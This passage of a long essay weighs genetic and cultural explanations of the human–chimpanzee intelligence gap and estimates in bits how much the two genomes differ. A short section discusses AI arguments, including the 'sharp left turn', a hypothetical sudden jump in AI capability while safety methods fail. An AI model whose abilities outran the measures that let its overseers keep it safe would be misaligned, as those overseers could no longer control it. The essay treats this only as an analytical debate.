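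Herrmann and colleagues' results are the hardest to explain on the capacity view. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that learning from others is especially demanding because the learner has to follow somebody else's pace. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied solutions with one or two stages, but only children copied one with three. But following a reward as its container changes place also happens at the experimenter's pace, and chimpanzees scored 0.70 on that task, compared with 0.57 for the children. The chimpanzees scored only 0.10 on copying solutions that Herrmann and colleagues describe as simple. A shortage of general capacity doesn't explain why the same animals did well on one task and so badly on the other. At least some change specific to social learning seems likely, though it could be a change in what apes attend to or care about.

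### What the view needs from the genome

Pinker and Bloom put the difference between the two genomes at about 40 million letters, or 10 megabytes at two bits each, and they think this is ample room for an innate grammar. About half of the letters changed on the human side. Even if only one in a thousand of these 20 million changes had any effect, that would leave 20,000, so the number of letters alone doesn't rule out that human intelligence took many separate adaptations.

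They add that, in the extreme case, the differences might affect every gene, just as changing one bit in every byte of a text would change every character. The comparison overstates the effect, because a protein with one altered amino acid often works as before.

Much of the machinery behind human intelligence could be old. The basic operations for handling symbols may lie in the 99 per cent of DNA that humans share with chimpanzees. Pinker and Bloom suggest that a mutation could have placed copies of an existing operation in the circuits for communication, where selection then adapted them to language. Because a copy takes few bits to specify, a new mental ability need not involve a long new stretch of DNA.

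The view needs many functional changes that could arise and spread independently, since selection for better grammar need not have improved the reading of faces. Most would have to act in particular circuits during brain development, because a change that affected the whole cortex would alter every ability at once. Changes in enhancers, like the one Carroll infers in sticklebacks, are natural candidates. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that there is no genetic evidence for circuits dedicated to language or to understanding other minds. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because no single gene would stand out if an ability depended on hundreds of small changes. A large set of human-specific changes that affect different circuits and show signs of selection would support the view much more than one conspicuous gene would, provided that selection had time to establish so many.

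## The view that culture carries most of the difference

If people learn most of what sets them apart from apes, natural selection had far less to encode in the genome. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes how the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. One person would be unlikely to invent such a procedure alone. People learned it from their elders and occasionally improved it. Anthropologists call this build-up of improvements over generations cumulative culture. If much of what looks like superior human intelligence is knowledge of this kind, the genetic change only had to make people good enough at learning from one another for the knowledge to start accumulating.

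Recent history makes this view plausible, because genes can explain little of what happened in the 12,000 years, or about 480 generations, between the first farms and the first particle accelerators. The philosopher Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that early humans presumably had about the same potential as we do to learn physics, but no surrounding culture to teach it. However, this evidence is about the difference between early and modern humans, so it doesn't show how early humans differed from apes.

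### How learning could reshape the genes

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) proposes a feedback between culture and genes. Some animals copy one another well enough for useful knowledge to outlive its inventor. As this knowledge accumulates, individuals who can absorb more of it survive more often and leave more offspring. Selection then favours larger brains, closer attention to skilled companions and a longer youth in which to learn. Better learners preserve more knowledge, which continues the selection for learning.

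The simulations used 50 groups that started with ten individuals each. A larger brain lowered an individual's chance of surviving but could hold more knowledge, which raised that chance. Individuals learned by themselves or from a parent, and some learned again later from the best-informed members of the parent's generation. The tendency to learn from others started at zero and could evolve. Under most conditions it stayed low, and selection produced species that relied on their own discoveries. Only a narrow range of conditions led to almost complete reliance on others, even though the simulations covered only fairly accurate copying. Part of the reason is that copying has no benefit when nobody knows anything worth copying, so individual learners must first build up a stock of knowledge.

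Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, also found that such a cycle can run away, most readily when some learned behaviours benefit the individual and others benefit the group. Both simulations show that the feedback is possible and could be rare, but not that it happened, since the link between brain size, knowledge and survival is an assumption of the models.

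### When knowledge grows and when it shrinks

Henrich's model follows one skill, such as making nets, in a population of N learners. Everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies typically fall short by an amount *α*, because learners see only what the expert does and must guess the rest. Copies also vary, by an amount *β*, so a few learners surpass the expert through luck or experiment. Henrich assumes that this scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The average skill then changes in each generation by

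−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln N)

The most skilled of N people is on average *β* ln N above the group's mean, and the average copy is *α* − 0.577*β* below the person copied. Average skill grows only if the advantage of copying the most skilled person outweighs the loss in copying, which requires more than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577) learners. Accurate copying isn't enough by itself, because if every copy were perfect, *α* and *β* would both be zero and the skill would never change.

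For a skill that is hard to copy, with *α* = 8 and *β* = 1, the threshold is about 1,670 learners. The average skill rises by 0.87 per generation with 4,000 learners and falls by 0.52 with 1,000. The table also includes two easier skills.

| Copying loss *α* (with *β* = 1) | Learners needed for growth | Change with 1,000 learners | Change with 4,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +2.48 | +3.87 |
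| 7 | 616 | +0.48 | +1.87 |
| 8 | 1,670 | −0.52 | +0.87 |

Henrich assumes that all humans have the same learning abilities and uses the model to compare populations. But the table also shows how a small genetic change could have a large effect. If 1,000 learners inherited slightly better attention or memory, and *α* fell from 8 to 7, a skill that had been decaying would improve with each generation. With only 50 learners, a skill improves only if *α* is below about 4.5, so animals in small, isolated groups could fail to build on one another's inventions even if they copied fairly well.

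In some societies children seem to learn most crafts from their parents instead of from the best craftsman. Henrich shows that this slows the change in either direction but does not alter the threshold.

### Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

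Some of the difference came from loss. Tasmanians had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as the model predicts for skills that are easier to copy. Henrich estimates that only about 800 of the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians alive when Europeans arrived were potential learners of any one craft, because men and women did different work and children and old people wouldn't have been taking up new skills. If he is right, a large difference in technology arose between peoples with the same inherited abilities.

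Other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave up these things because they were better off without them. For example, grease and ochre on the skin might protect against the cold better than clothes, and seals might be a better food than fish. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and offered similar food, fished, sewed capes and leggings, and hunted with bows, nets and barbed spears. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The evidence that Tasmanians once fished is doubtful, since the old fish bones found there may have come from the stomachs of seals, but Henrich's argument doesn't depend on it.

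The role of population size is more questionable. In Henrich's model, every learner can observe the whole population. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, divided the population into groups and gave learners small social networks. Population size then had little effect on average skill under a wide range of conditions, while network size and copying error usually mattered much more. Read (2012) denies that the data from Tasmania, or data on fishing in Oceania, support Henrich's model. These objections weaken Henrich's explanation of what happened in Tasmania. But copying error is still a main influence on whether knowledge accumulates in Baldini's model, and it is the part of the model that could connect culture to genes.

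Laboratory experiments give some support to both parts. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews studies in which people improve paper aeroplanes or baskets and pass them on to the next participant. Improvements accumulate more readily when participants can teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups. Participants don't need to understand why a design works, as long as they copy the successful ones. But all the participants had human brains and a lifetime of human culture.

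### What chimpanzees learn from one another

Chimpanzees have traditions too. For example, some communities crack nuts with stones and others don't. Some researchers think each animal reinvents the technique, helped by seeing where others work and what they use. They call the behaviours that members of a species can invent for themselves its "zone of latent solutions", and think only humans copy know-how from outside this zone. Captive apes have invented nut cracking without seeing it done. If apes can't learn anything from others that they couldn't discover alone, their culture can't accumulate.

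van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at Chimfunshi, a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a box that released peanuts if an animal fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open against a spring, put the ball into a hole and let the drawer close. Nobody solved it in three months, with about 75 balls lying around. The box stayed for another eight months under looser supervision, and caretakers never found a ball inside.

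The researchers then trained one female from each group, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch her in 39 two-hour sessions over two months. Of the other 64 chimpanzees, 14 learned to work the box, each after watching at least nine successes from close by. Animals that had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. The researchers estimated that watching others accounted for somewhere between 18.5 and 100 per cent of the learning.

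This is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others something they are unlikely to invent, but weaker evidence that they copy know-how. Van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that the animals might have learned only what to use and where. Between the two phases, the researchers also moved the box to the mesh of the indoor quarters and began handing out the peanuts themselves. No group went through the second phase without a trained demonstrator, so some of the animals might have solved the box there unaided.

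The chimpanzees' individual results varied widely. Rachel learned after watching nine successes, while Renate watched 406 and never learned. In Henrich's terms, chimpanzee copying may be possible but too unreliable to build on. In comments published by Utrecht University, van Leeuwen calls the work "only one study" and says that humans have a much stronger inclination to learn from others, even when an action seems pointless. He suspects that the main reasons for the difference between human and chimpanzee culture lie elsewhere.

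The negative results are hard to interpret. In a field experiment that van Leeuwen and colleagues describe, researchers gave wild chimpanzees nuts and stones at two sites for more than a year, and none of the roughly 20 that visited learned to crack the nuts. Critics replied that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts.

### Apes in human company

Growing up among people changes what an ape can do, but the ape remains much less like a human than it should if access to culture made most of the difference on its own. The psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home from infancy, and after years of coaching she could say about four words. This was an unfair test, because apes control their voices poorly. Kanzi, a bonobo, did better with a keyboard of symbols, which he picked up as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother.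 He also came to understand many spoken requests. But his own combinations of symbols stayed short, as did the strings of signs produced by the chimpanzees that Pinker discusses.

Adults show the same limit. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* tested four chimpanzees at Chimfunshi under six conditions that offered information about making and using sharp stone flakes. None learned the skill, though some may have had close contact with people when young. This experiment tells us less than the home-reared apes do, because it tested only four animals and adults may be too old to start.

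The opposite experiment, raising a child with no culture, would be unethical. If the child grew up to reason no better than an ape, that would be the strongest evidence for the view. We know that culture isn't sufficient, but without this experiment we have to guess how much the human brain could do alone. If the brain and culture are both necessary, it may not make sense to ask what share of the difference is due to each.

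### Two arguments about AI

Vinding uses the cultural view to reject the common analogy that future AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. He thinks two steps account for the gap in understanding and technology between humans and chimpanzees, one from no symbolic language to a rich one and the other from no cumulative technology to technology that keeps improving. Both happened through exchange among people over thousands of years, and neither can happen twice. An AI could have better physics than ours, but it couldn't repeat the step from no physics to physics. He concludes that a single AI is unlikely to leap suddenly ahead of everyone else.

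There may be thresholds we haven't reached, even though each can be crossed only once. We might not be able to name them, just as a chimpanzee couldn't have listed symbolic language among the things it lacked. Vinding's starting point of zero is also too low if chimpanzees can learn skills from one another that they can't invent.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the sudden rise of humans to culture. People often cite that rise when they predict a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly expand across many fields while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Without culture, what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only selection on genes carries anything forward. Culture lets some of that learning survive.

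He estimates the effect by supposing that a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion steps of learning for each step of selection. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn is added to shared knowledge, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The figure is only illustrative, because it treats a step of learning as equal to a step of selection, although learning changes a single brain and selection acts on a whole population. Most of what each child learns, such as how to walk, also adds nothing to shared knowledge.

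Pope argues that AI developers have no such reserve, because they already spend most of their computing power on learning rather than on an outer search like evolution's. He allows that AI systems could speed up progress by doing AI research or gathering their own training data, but expects a less abrupt change than the human one. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one case doesn't make it worthless as evidence. Pope's explanation is also incomplete, because chimpanzees pass on some of what they learn and it leaves open why their stock of knowledge doesn't keep growing. If the answer is a threshold like Henrich's, a small improvement in learning could still set off the kind of large change Pope wants to rule out.

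### What the genes must still supply

Culture requires brains that can absorb it, and more culture requires more capable brains. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, points out that each generation has to learn what the last one knew before it can add anything. In his models, this learning takes longer as the stock of knowledge grows, until nobody has time left to innovate and knowledge stops growing. The limit depends on how quickly people learn, and so partly on their genes.

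The cultural view therefore has to accept quite a few inherited differences. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists early improvements in copying that may have evolved genetically, or through genes and culture together: attending to the same thing as another person, understanding what others think, tolerating their company, and sophisticated language. Vinding accepts that humans are individually better at learning language, more inclined to learn from others, and more cooperative within their own group. Muthukrishna and colleagues add a larger brain and a longer youth. Toddlers' lead over apes in copying solutions is consistent with these differences. So is the proposal that humans have more information capacity, since greater capacity should reduce losses in copying.

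On this view, the genetic difference does not have to account for the content of human knowledge, such as how to make an arrow or do algebra. The view also distinguishes the genetic change that first let our ancestors accumulate knowledge from the changes that followed, which a comparison of living humans and chimpanzees counts together. The first change may have been tiny, perhaps only a slight reduction in how much knowledge was lost in copying. Once knowledge was accumulating, it created selection for better learners, and the genetic changes that followed may have been far more numerous.

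## How many differences there are, and how many bits they hold

The accounts of human intelligence described so far require anywhere from one changed DNA letter, for Merge, to many thousands of separate changes. All of these changes must be among the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes. Geneticists estimate that the genomes differ by about 1 per cent or about 15 per cent, depending on what they count. To put an upper limit on how much these differences could specify, we have to measure them in bits.

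### The draft of 2005

*Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) gave the first count across the whole genome. The consortium aligned about 2.4 billion letters of DNA from Clint, a captive male chimpanzee of West African descent, with the human genome. The two differed at 1.23 per cent of the aligned positions, or about 35 million substitutions across the genome. They also differed by about five million insertions and deletions (indels).

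Some of these differences are variation within one species, so they don't distinguish all humans from all chimpanzees. The consortium compared only one copy of each species' genome, and it estimated that such variation accounts for 14 to 22 per cent of the substitutions. That leaves at most 1.06 per cent of the compared bases that differ between all humans and all chimpanzees. Geneticists can now check this directly. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved* aligns eight copies of the human genome with 12 from other apes to tell the two kinds of difference apart.

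The rate also varies along the genome. It is 0.94 per cent on the X chromosome and 1.9 per cent on the Y, probably because the cells that make sperm divide many more times than those that make eggs, so more copying errors arise in males. A Y chromosome is always in a male, while an X spends only about a third of its time in one.

Indels are less numerous than substitutions but involve more DNA. Among those that the consortium could measure fully, 45 per cent were a single letter long and 96 per cent were no longer than 20 letters, but the 70,000 or so longer than 80 letters contained 73 per cent of the affected DNA. Each species has 40 to 45 million letters that the other lacks, about 90 million in all, or some three per cent of the genome. Adding this to the substitutions gives a total difference of roughly four per cent. This is presumably why NHGRI's *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps,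 Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005) reports that humans and chimpanzees share 96 per cent of their DNA sequence.

The proteins are even more alike. Of 13,454 matched gene pairs, 29 per cent encode identical proteins in the two species, and the typical protein differs by two amino acids, one changed in each lineage. Mutations that change an amino acid survived at only 23 per cent of the rate of silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged. If silent mutations are neutral, selection removed about 77 per cent of the mutations that changed an amino acid.

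The consortium attributed most of the differences to chance, and the total is about what chance would produce. In Sandwalk's *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), the biochemist Larry Moran calculates that a difference of 1.4 per cent amounts to about 44 million substitutions, or 22 million in each lineage. He assumes 100 new mutations per generation, nearly all neutral, which means that 100 become fixed per generation. At that rate, 22 million substitutions take 220,000 generations. With generations of 27.5 years, this is about six million years, close to the age of the split.

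The agreement is less exact than it looks. The figure of about 100 mutations is normally a count per child, and a child has two copies of the genome. By the formula given earlier, neutral changes build up at the rate per copy, which would be 50, so the calculated time doubles to 12 million years. Part of the excess is expected, because many stretches of DNA had begun to diverge within the ancestral population before the species separated. Even if it is off by a factor of two, the calculation supports the view that neutral change could have produced nearly all of the differences.

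### The complete genomes of 2025

The 2005 chimpanzee genome had gaps, especially in long, recently duplicated stretches of DNA. Researchers had also tended to map incomplete ape sequences onto the better human genome, which makes it easy to miss DNA that humans don't have. Yoo and colleagues avoided both problems by assembling each ape genome independently, with 215 of 290 chromosomes complete from end to end.

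They measured two kinds of difference in each million-letter segment. Substitution divergence is the share of positions in one genome where the other has a different letter. Gap divergence is the share of positions in one genome with no aligned counterpart in the other. The table gives the results for the chromosomes other than X and Y.

| Genomes compared | Substitution divergence | Gap divergence |
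|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee | 1.5–1.6% | 12.5–13.3% |
| Human and gorilla | 1.9–2.0% | 17.9–27.3% |
| Gorilla and gorilla | 0.58% | 13.8% |
| Chimpanzee and chimpanzee | 0.27% | 8.8% |
| Human and human | 0.16% | perhaps 3–4% |

In their supplement, Yoo and colleagues give the substitution divergence between humans and chimpanzees as 0.15 to 0.16 per cent, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. At that figure, a person would differ from a chimpanzee no more than from another person. Gap divergence would also be about 80 times as large as substitution divergence, although they report ratios between 5 and 15. The human–gorilla figure has the same problem.

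The figure for two humans is the least certain, because it comes from a reader's comment on a blog and other estimates are higher. Yoo and colleagues describe an attempt to combine 90 copies of the human genome into a single map, which had to leave out about 167 million letters per genome, or five per cent. A similar map of humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas left out an average of 380 million, or 12 per cent. These measures differ from gap divergence, but they also show that a good part of the DNA that doesn't align between species doesn't align between people either.

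Both kinds of divergence are lower on the X chromosome than on the ordinary chromosomes, and higher on the Y. This is the same pattern as in 2005.

### What fills the gaps

More than half of an ape's genome consists of repeats. Some are transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves or move to new places. Others are satellites, in which a short unit repeats over and over, sometimes for millions of letters. Satellites vary most between apes. They make up 4.9 per cent of the genome in Bornean orangutans and 13 per cent in gorillas. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas have large blocks of them near the ends of their chromosomes.

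Such DNA is hard to align. If one genome has 3,000 copies of a unit and the other has 5,000, at least 2,000 copies have no partner, and it may be impossible to tell which copies correspond. Yoo and colleagues therefore list missing data and alignment failures as possible causes of gap divergence, along with real gains and losses of DNA.

They also catalogued the regions whose structure differs between apes, which total an average of 327 million letters, or ten per cent of the genome, in each lineage. Most of the categories they list are rich in satellite DNA, such as the centromeres, where the cell's machinery attaches to a chromosome during division. But the catalogue also contains many gene-rich segmental duplications, so not all of the unaligned DNA can be dismissed. Rocha, Lou and Sudmant (2024), in *Structural variation in humans and our primate kin*, report that structural differences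 of this general kind account for most of the letters that differ, both between primate species and within them.

One mutation can add many letters, so the percentage difference depends on whether we count mutations or letters. The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) illustrates this with an invented alignment of 60 letters that contains one substitution and one insertion of nine letters. Counting mutations gives two differences in 60, or 3.3 per cent, while counting letters gives ten in 60, or 16.7 per cent. This choice accounts for most of the gap between "one per cent" and "15 per cent". Suntsova and Buzdin (2020), in *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*, trace the smaller number to early comparisons of protein-coding DNA, but King and Wilson's comparison, based on heating double-stranded DNA, had given about the same result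 for DNA in general.

### The larger figure in public argument

Opponents of evolutionary theory began citing the 2025 results within weeks. In Salvo's *The “1 Percent” Deception*, Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute, a think tank that promotes intelligent design, adds substitution and gap divergence and concludes that the human and chimpanzee genomes differ by 14.0 to 14.9 per cent. He calls the one per cent figure an "icon of evolution", meaning a popular but false argument for common ancestry. In May 2025 he asked the Smithsonian's natural history museum to correct an exhibit that gives the difference as 1.2 per cent. The museum replied that it would take new discoveries into account in future updates.

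Luskin's critics point to the differences within species. According to The Panda's Thumb, he had reproduced the chart of gap divergence without its lower part, which shows that two gorillas can differ by 13.8 per cent, more than the 13.3 per cent between a human and a chimpanzee. He later restored the full chart. He said he had shortened it for simplicity, and that differences within species were irrelevant because he was only arguing that biologists had been wrong to put the human–chimpanzee difference at one per cent.

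He has a point about the popular claim. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Human and chimp genome comparison* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025), also considers it wrong to say that the whole genomes are 98 per cent the same. But Coyne adds that either method of counting gives the same family tree, with chimpanzees and bonobos closest to us, then gorillas, then orangutans. Since such a gap divergence also occurs between two gorillas, it can't be evidence that humans and chimpanzees have no common ancestor.

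Luskin also argues that DNA which fails to align must be very different, and that critics have no right to assume that repeats are junk. But some repeats fail to align because they have too many similar counterparts. His second point is partly fair, since he cites research in which repeated DNA takes unusual shapes that can affect how genes work, but this doesn't show that the number of copies matters much. A repeat that some people have and others lack can hardly be part of what all humans need for intelligence.

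One of Coyne's readers suggested a better way to measure similarity: compress the two genomes separately and then together, and see how much space the second adds to the first. This would give a practical estimate of conditional description length. Nobody in the discussion tried it, but the published counts are enough for an approximate answer.

### From substitutions to bits

Suppose that someone who has the chimpanzee genome goes through its aligned letters one at a time, and we have to tell them how to turn it into the human one. At each site they need to know whether the letter changes. If a share *p* of the sites change, an efficient code spends on average

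H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per site on that yes-or-no question. This is the entropy of the event, and it is small when nearly all the answers are "no". If the letter does change, they also need to know which of the three other letters replaces it, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average cost per site is therefore H(*p*) + *p* log₂ 3.

With *p* = 0.0123, the two terms are 0.096 and 0.019, which add up to 0.115 bits per site. Over 2.85 billion sites, this makes about 330 million bits, or 41 megabytes.

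Each substitution takes about 9.4 bits to specify, far fewer than the 34 bits given earlier for a single substitution somewhere in the genome. This is because a long list in order can give the distance from each change to the next, which averages only 81 letters. The positions still take up more than four-fifths of the total. Nielsen's allowance of two bits per differing letter leaves out the positions, as does Yudkowsky's figure of 7.5 megabytes.

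About half of the substitutions occurred in the human lineage. Listing those for someone who has the common ancestor's genome takes about 180 million bits. This is slightly more than half of the 330 million bits for all the substitutions, because the changes are further apart and each one takes another bit to locate.

These figures are upper limits, since patterns in the mutations could allow a shorter description. For example, the consortium found that places where a C is followed by a G make up 2.1 per cent of the aligned letters but contain a quarter of the substitutions. Even if the reader knew these places in advance, though, using a separate rate for them would shorten the list by less than a tenth.

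The 2025 estimate of the substitution rate is higher, in part because the newer genomes include more of the fast-changing DNA. With *p* = 0.0155, encoding the substitutions takes 0.14 bits per site. The same number of sites contains about 44 million substitutions, which take 400 million bits, or 50 megabytes. The human share is about 220 million bits.

### Indels and repeats

Describing an indel takes a position, a length, and one bit to mark it as an insertion or a deletion. With five million indels spread over 2.85 billion letters, each position takes about 11 bits. Most indels are short, so about four bits usually cover the length. This makes 16 bits per indel and 80 million bits in all. The number of indels is uncertain, because in one passage the consortium mentions about five million in each species, which would double this part of the estimate.

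Writing out the inserted letters, the 40 to 45 million that the consortium found only in humans, would take another 80 to 90 million bits, but most of the DNA in long insertions doesn't need to be spelled out. *Characterization and potential functional significance of human-chimpanzee large INDEL variation* examines some 26,400 of the larger indels and attributes 77 per cent of the insertions to retrotransposons, which spread by making copies of themselves. The chimpanzee genome already contains thousands of examples of these elements, so it is enough to specify which one to copy.

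The same applies to the unaligned DNA in the complete genomes. Thirteen per cent of 3.1 billion letters is about 400 million, which would take 800 million bits at two bits each. But if each stretch is a copy of something the reader already has, with two letters in a hundred changed, the formula for substitutions gives 0.17 bits per letter, or about 70 million bits. The two per cent is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a gap divergence ten times the substitution divergence doesn't hold ten times as much information.

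Adding 70 million bits for the copied DNA to 80 million for the positions and lengths gives a rough allowance of 150 million. Of the larger indels, 61 per cent occurred in the human lineage. If the same holds for the smaller ones, the human share is about 90 million bits. Adding the substitutions brings the total for all changes to the genome in the human lineage to about 310 million bits, or 39 megabytes.

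### Removing what doesn't matter

Most of these 39 megabytes describe neutral changes. To estimate how many describe changes that affect the brain, we can apply the argument's second and third premises as filters, but neither filter has a reliable value.

Researchers usually find DNA that matters by looking for constraint, that is, for stretches that have changed less over evolutionary time than neutral DNA would. Most of the genome shows no constraint. Moran's 2023 book about the human genome is subtitled *90% of Your Genome Is Junk*, and a tenth is a convenient starting value for the fraction that matters. If the substitutions are spread evenly, 2.2 million of the 22 million on the human side fall in that tenth.

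Nielsen assumed that the brain's share was one half, but there are reasons to use a lower figure. Sapolsky found few brain-specific genes that differ much between the species, and The Panda's Thumb cites a 2005 study by Khaitovich and colleagues in which the differences in gene activity between humans and chimpanzees were particularly small in the brain. The table therefore also includes a share of one tenth. The table covers only substitutions, and indels might add about half as much again.

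| Substitutions included | Number | Bits for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lineages | 44 million | 9.0 | 400 million bits (50 MB) |
| Human lineage only | 22 million | 10.0 | 220 million bits (28 MB) |
| In the tenth of the genome that matters | 2.2 million | 13.4 | 30 million bits (3.7 MB) |
| Half of those affect the brain | 1.1 million | 14.4 | 16 million bits (2 MB) |
| A tenth of those affect the brain | 220,000 | 16.7 | 3.7 million bits (0.5 MB) |

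As the list of substitutions becomes sparser, each one takes more bits to locate, so removing 90 per cent of the changes removes somewhat less than 90 per cent of the information.

The first filter could be wrong in either direction, but it probably lets through too much, because constrained DNA has fewer differences than its share of the genome would predict. If all of it were as strongly conserved as the protein-altering sites, only about 2.5 per cent of the substitutions would fall there, or 550,000 instead of 2.2 million. Many of these would still be harmless, or slightly harmful changes that spread by chance.

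But the filter also discards changes that may be among the most important. Constraint is evidence that DNA was already useful in earlier species. If a mutation in the human lineage turned a useless stretch of DNA into an enhancer, that stretch would show no constraint in other animals, and the filter would remove it.

Constraint is also hard to measure among close relatives. Yoo and colleagues used a program that scores each letter between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to a conserved stretch. The average score was at first 0.964, as if nearly the whole genome were conserved. Too few changes have accumulated among apes for the program to distinguish letters that selection protected from letters that hadn't mutated yet. They then used as their neutral standard the positions in genes where any of the four letters gives the same amino acid, and adjusted the program until its conserved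 stretches matched known protein-coding DNA as closely as possible. The average fell to 0.276. This is more realistic, but a program tuned to recognise genes may not recognise enhancers.

The brain filter has even less evidence behind it. A gene or an enhancer can be active in both the brain and the liver, so a single change can affect both. A change can also affect the brain without affecting intelligence, for example by altering the sense of smell. Both one half and one tenth are guesses, and the plausible range might be wider.

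### An estimate of 25,000 bits

A commenter on an internet forum reached a much smaller figure by starting from changes that looked important. Human accelerated regions (HARs) are stretches of DNA that barely changed across other mammals or vertebrates but changed unusually fast in the human lineage. The commenter cites about 2,700 HARs, at least 250 of which seem to act as enhancers in the developing brain. Specifying a position in the genome takes about 30 bits, and each region might contain only a few important changes. From this, the commenter estimates that the human and chimpanzee programs for brain development differ by about 25,000 bits, or three kilobytes, but adds that many other genes and switches may be involved.

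The comment doesn't show the multiplication, but 25,000 bits for 250 regions is 100 bits per region. That is enough to specify about three substitutions, each taking roughly 30 bits for the position and two for the letter. The commenter's example of a small change is *FOXP2*, a gene associated with speech, whose protein differs between humans and chimpanzees at two amino acids. It isn't the best example; Coyne notes that later research found the gene's apparently rapid evolution in humans to be an artefact.

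Another participant objected that small changes to switches can affect whole networks of genes, so we can't measure their importance in bits. But description length measures the information needed to specify a change, not the size of its effects. The chimpanzee genome already contains the networks, so a change that redirects a thousand genes takes no more bits to specify than one that does nothing.

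The table's estimates for the brain are about 150 and 640 times larger than the forum estimate of 25,000 bits. The gap comes from the number of changes counted, which is roughly 750 in the forum estimate and 220,000 or 1.1 million in the table. The commenter allows more bits per substitution, which narrows the gap. The forum estimate includes only changes that researchers had already picked out as unusual, while the table includes everything left after two crude filters.

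The forum estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If the other 2,450 HARs also mattered to the brain, the same method would give 270,000 bits. The estimate also leaves out single changes in regions that didn't change fast enough to count as HARs, enhancers that arose from unconstrained DNA, duplicated genes and altered proteins. A typical protein has one amino acid that changed in the human lineage, so the 13,454 genes the consortium compared should have at least that many changes. At about 21 bits each, these come to 280,000 bits. Most of them are probably neutral, but if one in ten mattered to the brain, the proteins alone would exceed the commenter's whole total.

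The table's figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because they include every change in a constrained stretch, whether or not it had an effect. Closing the gap between three kilobytes and two megabytes would require knowing how many of the changes had an effect, which can't be learned from better counts of the letters. One way to limit that number is to estimate how many changes natural selection had time to establish.

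## How much of the difference natural selection could have written

Natural selection changes a population only when some individuals leave more offspring than others, and every species can produce only so many offspring. If each useful change uses up some of this limited capacity to reproduce, the number of useful changes is also limited, however many DNA letters differ. If the split was 6.5 million years ago, the human lineage has had about 260,000 generations. Multiplying this by a rate in bits per generation gives a total to compare with the number of differences counted in the genomes. Estimates of the rate range from a few hundredths of a bit to 600 bits, and most of the disagreement is about what happens when selection acts on many variants at once.

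### The cost of replacing one variant

Haldane made the first calculation in 1957. *Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015) explains it with a problem familiar to cattle breeders. Few animals excel at milk, meat and fertility at once, so a breeder who selects hard for milk can select less for meat and fertility.

Suppose a new variant makes up a share *p* of the population, and carriers of the old variant leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring. Selection then removes *s*(1 − *p*) of the population in each generation, and the new variant's share grows by about *sp*(1 − *p*). Each increase of Δ*p* therefore costs Δ*p*/*p*, and adding up these costs from the starting share *p*₀ until everybody has the variant gives

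total cost = ln(1/*p*₀)

The number of deaths and failures to reproduce needed to spread a favoured variant through a population does not depend on the strength of selection, because stronger selection causes more of them per generation but takes fewer generations. If people had one copy of each gene, these losses would add up to 6.9 times the size of the population for a variant that started as one copy in a thousand. People have two copies of most genes, so the total is higher. It doubles if a single copy of the variant gives half the benefit, and rises to about 1,000 times the population size if a single copy gives none.

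Haldane assumed that replacing one gene variant with another in a mammal population typically requires selective deaths equal to 30 times the population size, and that selection could remove ten per cent of each generation. Several replacements can overlap, but they share the same ten per cent, so they would average one per 300 generations. At this rate, the human lineage had time for about 870 useful substitutions across the whole body. It accumulated some 22 million substitutions in total, so selection would account for about one in 25,000.

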